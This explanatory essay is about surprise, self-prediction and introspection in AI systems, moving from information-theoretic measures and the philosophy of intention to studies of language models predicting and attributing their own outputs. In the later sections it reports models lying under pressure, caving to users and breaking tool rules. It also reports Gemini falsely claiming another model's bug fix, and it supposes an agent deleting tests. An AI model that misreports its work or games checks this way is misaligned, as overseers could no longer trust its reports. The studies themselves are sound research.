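H(y) is the entropy of the output, and H(y|x) is the entropy that remains once we know the input. The system estimates the mutual information I from its first n observations and again after m more. The difference between the two estimates is the mutual information surprise. Some change is normal as data accumulate, so Wang and colleagues derive a range within which the difference should stay if the true mutual information is constant. A difference above the range suggests a sudden gain in understanding, and one below it suggests that learning has stalled or gone backwards.

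In their simplest test, the rule was that the output is the last digit of the input. The system first saw 100 examples with inputs between 0 and 30. When it moved on to inputs between 30 and 100 under the same rule, the new measure stayed within its range, while surprisal and Bayesian surprise fluctuated from one observation to the next. When the researchers replaced the new outputs with random digits, the measure fell below its range. An agent could use this drop as a signal to stop watching a noisy television.

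This is useful for controlling a machine, but it stretches the word "surprise". The measure also fell below its range when the system chose the input 7 a hundred times and got 7 every time, which most people would call boring. A single event, however startling, cannot count as a surprise because the method needs at least two new observations. Wang and colleagues say the measure offers a path towards "self-aware" systems. It does monitor the system's own learning, but a program can do that without being aware of anything.

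### A language model steered by its changes of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to decide which scientific hypotheses a language model should test. The system receives a dataset but no research question. The model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments) proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it.

To measure the model's belief, the program asks it whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times without the results and 30 times with them, because sampling makes the answers vary. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before seeing the results and 3 times after. The program adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the count, so the prior belief is (24 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 0.78. For the posterior it pools both sets of answers, which gives (24 + 3 + 1)/(60 + 2) = 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts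 as surprising. If the model had answered "true" 8 times after seeing the results, the posterior would have been 0.53 and the result would not have counted.

A search similar to AlphaGo's then selects which earlier findings to build on, balancing those that led to surprises against those it has explored less. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, the system found 5–29% more results that surprised the model than other search methods did.

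People shared the model's surprise 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 63–71%). Oddly, the figures for people with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject were 64%, 66% and 62%, all below the overall figure. Agarwal and colleagues call these people domain experts, but they recruited them online and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad scientific or technical field, not expertise in the particular subject. The questionnaire asked how far people believed each hypothesis, not whether the result surprised them, so the 67% seems to measure how often a result went against their expectations.

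The researchers also asked the model directly whether it found a hypothesis surprising, and used its answers to guide the search. Only 11% of the resulting hypotheses surprised people. The model's changes of belief evidently predicted human surprise much better than its own reports did.

It is less clear whose beliefs changed. In an update from February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues describe a test using the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. GPT-4o's prior belief was 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers gave a belief of 0.51, as if its prior had been discarded. The program pooled the two sets of answers and got 0.74. The belief that guides the search therefore belongs to the whole system, including the pooling step, and not to the language model alone. The updated version also lets researchers choose how much weight new evidence gets, which changes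 the size of the measured surprise.

The system may have the same problem as a curious agent that keeps watching a television showing noise. If it tests 500 hypotheses on one set of data, some will seem true or false by chance, and a search for unexpected results will tend to favour these flukes. About 98% of the experiments the researchers checked followed their plans correctly, but a correctly run test can still give a misleading result. Repeating the tests with the most surprising results on fresh data would help show which findings are real.

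### What being surprised would require

*The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) describes human surprise as a sequence of processes. An unconscious mechanism continually compares what a person perceives with what they believe. If the two conflict, it produces a signal whose strength depends on the size of the conflict. A strong enough signal interrupts what the person is doing, draws attention to the event, and becomes conscious as the feeling of surprise. The person then checks what happened, looks for its cause, considers whether it matters, and revises their beliefs if necessary.

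There is good evidence for much of this. In one experiment, people tapped a key about eight times a second, and an unexpected object on the screen interrupted their tapping after as little as 200 milliseconds. In other studies, people first looked at a surprising object after about 400 milliseconds. Reisenzein and colleagues also report that people's ratings of their own surprise closely follow how unexpected the event was. But as of 2017 they knew of no study that had compared Bayesian surprise with these ratings.

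As with most lottery draws, an event can be improbable without surprising anyone. Macedo and colleagues (2009), in *Artificial Surprise*, give the example of an election in which three candidates each have a 1/3 chance, and propose comparing the event that happened with the most probable alternative:

surprise = log₂(1 + P(most probable event) − P(actual event))

This formula gives 0 for the election and for each of the 1,024 equally likely images, and 0.58 for tails in the coin example. It fits people's ratings reasonably well in several kinds of situation. However, it also gives 0 if a lottery draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so it needs something like Palm's account of how people describe an outcome.

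A better formula would still only measure the conflict. In Burda and colleagues' agents, the prediction error is a reward that gradually changes the agent's habits over many rounds of training, and it does not interrupt anything when it occurs. After training, the policy can run without the forward model, so an agent could keep changing the channel with nothing in it calculating surprise. AutoDiscovery comes closer, because a surprising result redirects its search. But the language model's weights stay the same, so if someone asks it about the hypothesis again without showing it the results, it will start from its old belief.

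Some artificial agents carry out more of the sequence. Macedo and Cardoso built one that explores a simulated town, guesses what each building is for, and goes to the one it expects to be most surprising. If it expects a hotel and finds a post office, it registers the conflict and updates its memory. It visits the building to learn more, but does not otherwise look for an explanation. An agent by Lorini and Castelfranchi revises its beliefs only when something relevant to its current task conflicts with what it expected.

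Whether such an agent is surprised depends partly on what "surprise" refers to. Reisenzein and colleagues identify surprise with the signal, and Macedo and colleagues accept that a weak signal could remain unconscious. On this view, a machine could be surprised without feeling anything, provided that the signal had the same function as in people. Anyone who thinks surprise is essentially a feeling will want evidence beyond the signal, an interruption or a search for causes.

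A person who sees static on a television may look twice, but soon works out that there is no signal and turns to something else. According to Reisenzein and colleagues, people store such explanations, so they need much less analysis the next time. An agent that could search for the cause and reach the same conclusion would have a reason to stop using the remote control, even though it still could not predict the next image.

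## A system that predicts its own next choice

A curious agent's forward model predicts only the results of an action the agent has already chosen, so the decision to press the button cannot conflict with its predictions. A system could also monitor itself in a different way, by predicting its decision before making it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can predict their own decisions while they are still making up their minds, and researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own choices better than an outside observer can.

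### Knowing what one is doing

"I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction or a statement of intention. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) distinguishes the two by how a student would defend the statement. A student making a prediction would give evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while one stating an intention would give a reason for wanting to fail, perhaps that it would annoy his parents.

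Anscombe holds that people know their intentional actions without observing them. A man who is asked why he is sawing a plank can therefore reject the question by saying, "I was not aware I was doing that." Newstead (2009) explains in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* that his act is then not intentional under the description "sawing the plank", though he may still have been intentionally sawing a thin strip of wood that lay on top of it.

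Newstead argues that this knowledge can come before the act. A teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she starts, whereas feedback from her muscles takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach her brain. She knows what she is doing only in fairly broad terms, since she can raise her arm without knowing which muscles are contracting. If Anscombe is right, the teacher never has to find out that she is writing on the board, so it cannot surprise her.

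### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he knows only that he is trying to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case about the future, in which someone intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he is forgetful.

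Some philosophers reply that these people intend only to try. But then, if the copies fail, the man has still done everything he intended, which sounds wrong. Others say that intending to act makes us more confident, but not certain, that we will. This view fits both cases, but accepting it means giving up the claim that we always know what we are doing.

Another reply is that people can be doing something they never finish. A woman is crossing the road even if a car hits her as she steps off the kerb. Similarly, the man can know that he is making ten copies even if he will have to go over some letters again. This reply works less well for the forgetful man, who doubts that he will even start.

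Speaks discusses a weaker principle, from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing something they believe they are doing. The man with the carbon paper believes he is pressing on it, so he is no longer a counterexample. But we can't use the principle to determine which descriptions of an act are intentional. Davidson's man at the light switch satisfies the principle because he knows he is flipping the switch, though he alerts the prowler unintentionally.

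*Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) defends Anscombe's original claim. Anscombe imagined a man who directs the construction of a building entirely by giving orders. He neither sees the site nor receives reports, so he has to imagine each stage to work out what the workers should do next. On Özaltun's reading, he knows what is actually happening at the site, not just what he intends or is trying to do. But if the workers have gone home, he cannot know that they are putting up a wall, however carefully he has planned it. He therefore has this kind of knowledge only if the workers carry out his orders, and he may be unable to tell whether he has it.

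Under any of these replies, the man could still be surprised by a blank bottom sheet, but he would be surprised by the result of pressing hard, not by his choice to do it. Similarly, an AI agent could predict every step it was going to take and still be wrong about the result, as AI agents often are. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents were asked to estimate their chances of completing a task, some that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. If such an agent gave success a probability of 0.77 every time, it would expect an average surprisal of 0.78 bits, but the actual average would be 1.74 bits.

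### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Anscombe's claim is mainly about people who have already decided what to do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, in 1977, and later Isaac Levi argued that someone who is still deciding cannot assign probabilities to her options. This view is known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, a choice has no surprisal for the person making it, because surprisal is calculated from a probability.

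Their main argument uses bets, which decision theorists often treat as a measure of belief. If you accept a bet that wins you £1 if it rains and costs you £99 if it doesn't, you presumably think rain is at least 99% likely. Suppose Ann values walking home at £5 and taking the bus at £3. A friend offers her a bet that wins her £1 if she walks and costs her £99 if she takes the bus. She can accept the bet and walk, which is worth £6 to her.

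On another day, the friend offers her £3 for taking the bus, with a penalty of £297 for walking. Taking the bus is now worth £6 to her, more than the £5 she would get from walking without the bet, so she accepts this offer too and takes the bus. Her tastes and her journey are the same on both days. If her bets measured her beliefs, she would be at least 99% sure that she would walk and at least 99% sure that she would take the bus.

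In general, Ann accepts a bet on an option if

value of the option + winnings > value of her best choice without the bet

The penalty doesn't appear in this condition because she can make sure she never pays it. The odds of a bet depend on both the penalty and the winnings, so her willingness to bet cannot reveal a probability. Levi also argued that if Ann were already certain she would not take the bus, taking it would no longer be an option for her, and she would have nothing left to decide.

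Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, challenges the inference from bets to beliefs. The friend's offer gives Ann a new reason to walk, so her response cannot show how likely she thought she was to walk before she heard it. She may have had a probability that the bet cannot measure. James Joyce, a decision theorist, argued in the same year that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thinks people need beliefs about their own decisions in order to decide at all, and that these beliefs help make themselves true. In his view, as Ann makes up her mind to walk, she becomes confident that she will, and that confidence helps cause her to walk.

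The philosopher Paul Grice thought that forming such a belief without enough prior evidence would be licensed wishful thinking. Michael Bratman objected to a related theory by arguing that if we were generally motivated to do what we expect to do, someone who expected to trip over a step would be motivated to trip. Joyce therefore needs some way to distinguish Ann's decision from her other expectations about herself. But even if Joyce's account of decisions is wrong, the betting argument can be wrong as well, because it shows only that a certain kind of bet cannot measure Ann's expectations, not that she has none.

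Prediction and deliberation can go on at the same time in a machine. Halfway through AlphaGo's search, another part of the program could count the simulations so far and estimate which move the search would choose. Levi could reply that this part is only an observer inside the program, because it doesn't choose the move.

### Lloyd's theorem

Spohn and Levi's argument concerns what a deliberator can believe, which is a separate question from how much calculation she would need to predict her decision correctly. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that even if fixed rules determine our decisions, we often cannot know what we will decide until we have thought it through. He considers only yes-or-no decisions and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate any decision-making process that obeys the known laws of physics. He then asks whether a general method could predict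 any decider's decision on any problem, given a description of both.

If there is no time limit, no method can predict every decision, including whether the decider ever reaches one. Such a method would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Real deciders have deadlines. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a limited number of steps, T, and counts silence at the deadline as "no". A predictor can now always get the answer by simulating the decider until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether a general method could always get it within the same number of steps. He uses an argument by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which starts by numbering all the deciders and all the problems and putting the decisions in a grid. The top corner might look like this:

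| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose some method could always fill in any cell before the deadline. We could use it to build a contrary decider that looks up the cell on the diagonal and gives the opposite answer. It would answer no to problem 1, yes to problem 2 and no to problem 3. Since the contrary decider also meets the deadline, it must have its own row in the grid, say row 50. The method must then correctly predict the decider's answer to problem 50. But the decider looks up that prediction and gives the opposite answer, so the prediction is wrong. Therefore no such method can exist.

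Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. They cannot answer every question about their own future decisions, and those with a deadline cannot always answer in time. He concludes that simulating its own decision process takes a decider more effort than simply making the decision.

Even a deterministic program may be unable to predict its decision with less calculation than it takes to make it. Suppose the decision takes a million steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. If there is no shortcut, the program can compute its decision only by carrying out the steps. Someone could run a copy first, but that prediction would take as much calculation as the decision. Similarly, AlphaGo's makers could inspect its code and weights and still not know which move it would play until they ran the search.

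The proof applies to methods that must work for every decider, so a particular decision may still be easy to predict. If a program calculates digits of π for an hour and then answers "no" whatever the digits are, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer at once. The deadline is also measured in steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer could finish simulating the decider before it decides.

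Lloyd gives an example from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order.

### A test of feeling free

Lloyd proposes a test in which deciders answer four questions about themselves: whether they make decisions, whether they use reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether they can at least partly simulate themselves and others, and whether they can predict their own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a computer or smartphone operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it decides which programs run and has to allocate memory to itself.

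Lloyd's test is about belief in free will, although he sometimes writes as if passing it were enough to have free will. He says that passing doesn't require consciousness, and that a very simple machine could cheat by always answering yes, yes, yes, no.

We can learn even less about control from the proof. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint may not know what she will do until she has thought it through, but this does not make her choice free in the ordinary sense. Lloyd's lunch order was easy to predict, but he chose it himself and could have changed it if the kitchen had run out of chillies. To find out whether a system controls its choice, we would need to know what it would have done if its reasons or circumstances had been different. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) restates Lloyd's argument as part of a separate inquiry into whether computation can make an agent the source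 of its choices.

### Training a language model to predict itself

An outside observer can easily find out what a language model would say by running it, but it is harder to find out whether the model has information about its next answer that another model could not learn from its past answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The researchers asked a model about an answer it would give, without letting it write out any reasoning first. For example, they might ask what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". They then gave the model the request itself separately and compared its answer with its forecast.

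Binder and colleagues found that, without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. They then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of request. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

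In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a different model, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests that it had not just memorised a description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then work out the answer's second character. This would fit Lloyd's view that a decider has to go through a decision to predict it. It would also explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long response, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model that isn't allowed to write anything down can simulate little of a story.

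Self-knowledge of this kind would still leave some surprise. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character would give "a" a probability of 0.7 and "e" a probability of 0.3, so "bear" would still have a surprisal of 1.7 bits. On a test like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A model trained to predict Llama had an average error of 21.3 points.

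Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied habits instead of single answers. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Betley's team trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then describe this habit with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) stresses that nobody had trained them to give such descriptions. Song and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with statements like these.

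### Similar models and shared knowledge

Song and colleagues also object that Binder's team did not control for how similar the models were. Llama resembles itself more than GPT-4o resembles it, so it may predict itself better without special access to its own workings. To test this, they compared 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

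Song and colleagues gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated which sentence it gave the higher probability. They also asked the model directly which sentence was better. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage in this experiment or in a similar one on predicting words. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

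This is a serious objection to Binder's interpretation, but Song and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. They did not train the models to predict themselves, and they asked about good English, not about what the model would write. The two can differ, since a person can judge a sentence ungrammatical and still say it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from both sets of results that models model themselves better than they model others, because they can use their own learned concepts. It adds that this doesn't show that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

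Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations contain useful information about their choices. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, with the explanation sometimes before the answer and sometimes after it. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of their errors that the explanation removes:

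gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which explanations reduce prediction errors, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Across 18 models, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. If predictors are wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, even 4.3 points means about 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. Because the replacements came from other families, similarity between models could still account for some of this advantage.

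In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models were no better than other models at predicting what would change their own behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 out of 30 attempts, but in only 1 out of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same facts the other was trained on. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Binder and colleagues had found something similar when they tested whether models could predict if Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was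 right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests that models might predict their own choices poorly because ordinary training rewards them for predicting text and giving good answers, but never for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

### What models say they would do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, lie under pressure or break a rule while using tools. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do so in different situations. The study covered nine sets of tests and 12 models, counting three twice because they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the correlation between different forecasts and a model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect and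 0 is none.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
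| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and its answers about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. However, when the behaviour was harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

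These results don't directly contradict Binder's. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent its next short answer as it processes a request, but that no single conversation represents how often it gives in to users across hundreds of them. A model might therefore have some access to what it is about to say but very little to its general habits. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed.

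Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' forecasts improved on the kind of question they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. The friend's bet causes a similar problem for Ann, because it changes the choice it was supposed to measure.

In most of these experiments, the forecast and the behaviour came from separate runs of the model, so the forecast was only a prediction and could not influence the behaviour. But when a coding agent writes "next I will run the tests" and reads those words before it acts, the sentence can guide what it does. If the agent deletes the tests instead, it may have made a bad prediction, but it may also have failed to carry out its plan.

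## A word put into a language model's mouth

A system can also check after the fact whether it meant to produce an output. This check is easy to test in language models, because the people running a model can insert text, called a prefill, into its reply. The model continues from the prefill as it would from its own words, since it calculates each new token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If an experimenter then asks the model whether it wrote or meant those words, its answer is a self-attribution, and the experimenter already knows whether it is right.

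### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of this kind on versions of Claude, the company's language model. Lindsey asked the models what word came to mind when they read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their reply. Lindsey next asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident, which was correct.

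A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and find that "bread" is an unlikely reply, much as an outsider could. Or it could use what it computed when it first read the sentence, including its prediction of its own reply, which would be more like remembering what it had in mind.

To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey altered the model's earlier internal states. Each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded these numbers when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted their average over 100 other words, which left a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then reran the conversation and added this pattern to the model's states as it read the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. The model was now more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread". It also made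 up reasons why it had thought of bread, including one so odd that the model backed away from it.

Any disturbance might have made the model more agreeable, so Lindsey also inserted patterns for random other words. The matching pattern reduced apologies more than a random one did. The model's verdict therefore depended on whether the pattern matched the word in its reply, not just on the interference.

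The model might also have said yes only because the pattern for "bread" was present when it answered the question. Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern only while the model read the follow-up question, after "bread" had already appeared, and found no similar effect. The pattern had to be present before "bread" appeared, as an intention to say the word would have to be. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had replaced what it read. In a related experiment with the same sentences, models could often copy the sentence and name the inserted word.

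These controls are good evidence that the verdict depends on states from before the reply, but they don't establish that those states were intentions. A model looks back at a sentence partly through the states it stored while reading it, so the altered states could also have changed what the model worked out afresh. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between the two explanations. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey speculates that some part of the network checks the reply against the model's earlier prediction of it. The method also puts the models in a situation that never arises in ordinary use.

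### How a model reads its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that a model recognises its own text without being asked. They measured how uncertain the model was about each next token as it read, using the entropy of its predictions. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, the median entropy was about 0.03 bits on its own chat replies and 2.5 bits on ordinary web pages.

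Web pages differ from chat replies in much more than their author, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been easy to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those. The gap between a model's own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights, and between about 0.14 and 0.58 bits per token in models with about 70 billion.

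Base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, did not show this effect. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of training. The effect first appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After training on which of two answers people preferred, it extended to the model's text elsewhere. This is puzzling because neither stage requires a model to practise on its own output. G. and Lindsey say they have no complete explanation.

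They describe the change as a move from simulating a character towards acting as one. But low entropy shows only that the model is confident about what comes next, which could also happen when it reads a familiar style without representing the text as its own.

Part of the effect seems to come from how models respond to surprising input. G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added one more token, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to very unlikely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

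(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, S is the token's surprisal, and H′ is the entropy afterwards. S − H therefore measures how far the token's surprisal exceeded its expected value. The slope a was similar in all the conditions tested, and a more surprising token left the model less certain about what would follow. The constant β was close to zero for the base model and for the post-trained model reading web text, but strongly negative at the start of the post-trained model's own reply.

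Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2, β is −0.3 and H is 2 bits. A token with the expected surprisal of 2 bits reduces the entropy by 30%, to 1.4 bits. A token with a surprisal of 6 bits raises it by 10%, to 2.2 bits. If β were zero, the 2-bit token would leave the entropy unchanged.

The researchers also found a pattern in Llama's internal states that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the states towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. Another pattern tracked the entropy itself, but pushing the states along it had almost no effect, so a network can evidently represent a quantity without making much use of it.

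### Settled topics and swapped plans

If you ask a post-trained model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it has probably selected the food before it produces the first token. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open requests like this and collected 50 answers to each. For every request, the post-trained version's answers covered a much narrower range of topics than the base version's. Random draws seldom changed the topic, so the request itself must have largely determined it.

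The researchers then started the model's answer for it with words such as "Haggis is". The rest of the post-trained model's answer had higher entropy when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite, perhaps because any topic it was given narrowed what might come next.

In another test, they told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer (a prefill), and asked it to finish the answer and then give a verdict. For five of the eight topics, the model reliably reported short prefills, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Haggis is a good reply to "think of a food", so a mismatch with the request cannot explain this. The model may have compared the prefill with the topic it would have chosen, but it could also have noticed an unfamiliar style.

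As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to calculate them again. G. and Lindsey next replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the request about haggis, so that they fitted the prefill. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

They could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened. They let the model answer an open request freely, then swapped in the results for a request about a specific topic. For all eight subjects, the swap caused a false report at one or more points.

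G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped material as the model's stored plan, but it must also have contained the request. An essay on pizza is an odd response to "Describe haggis" whoever wrote it, so a mismatch with the request may have caused some of the false alarms. The verdicts without a swap are better evidence that the model compares its answer with what it would have chosen.

The timing of the swap suggests that the model does not reach its verdict by using its surprise signal. The swap could change the verdict even if the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. By then, the model had processed the whole answer using its original stored results, so the surprise signals from that answer were unchanged. The comparison behind the verdict must therefore have happened when the model was about to report.

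G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the patterns for surprise and entropy and one containing everything else. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect. The implicit signal and the explicit report therefore use different mechanisms, at least in this model, which was well behind the best models when the study appeared.

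A model's denial can be poor evidence about what it has registered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added an internal pattern for a concept to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it read the first part of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept. The probability that it said yes was 0.3%, against 0.2% when they had inserted nothing. Yet the researchers could read clear signs of the insertion from layers near the end of the network, though the last few layers weakened them. After the model had read a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability of a yes rose to 39.9% with an insertion and 0.8% without one.

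### Indie games or blockbusters

A model may reject a harmful prefill because it is harmful, without noticing that somebody else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by asking about trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text supporting the option the model did not prefer, and let the model continue from there.

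The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detected the prefill if it said afterwards that some of the text was not its own, and it resisted if its final answer did not follow the inserted opinion. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
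| At the start of its answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written. The other seven models rarely did, at most about 8% of the time. But four of the eight models detected almost none of the prefills.

A model can resist an inserted opinion without detecting that it was inserted. Wang and colleagues inserted an earlier reply in which Opus 4.5 seemed to prefer a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. When asked for a final answer, the model chose the wildflowers and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." This was its usual preference, but it treated the inserted opinion as its own and explained a change of mind that had never happened.

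Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Having another model reword a prefill without changing the opinion made the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it nearly five times as high, but had little effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the prefill contradicted Opus 4.5's preference.

When prefills were written to imitate Opus 4.5's usual replies, the detection rates in the table fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. Google's Gemma 3 detected only 1% of prefills rewritten in capital letters but 96% of those rewritten in a cutesy internet style full of misspellings.

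Much of this detection may not require access to earlier internal states. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual format or structure 97% of the time, usually a visible marker that it rarely writes in reply to casual questions. Anyone familiar with its normal replies could notice the same thing. Still, the rates in the table underestimate what the model can do, since it detected 95% of the prefills in its reasoning with the most effective prompting that the researchers tried.

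### Taking credit for successful work

Wang and colleagues also showed models complete records of work and asked whether they had produced them. Some records came from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. In one case, Gemini claimed a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made and checked, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

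Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, disowning almost all the software work it saw, including most of its own successful attempts. In another test, Opus 4.5 correctly answered that messages from GPT-5.2 were not its own, but for a poor reason. It cited hidden tags that the researchers' software had accidentally added to the messages.

Scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers averaged how often a model claimed its own work and how often it disowned other models' work, so guessing would score 50%. On the software records, Opus 4.5 scored 80% with one question but only 54% with another that did not mention that someone might have inserted the text.

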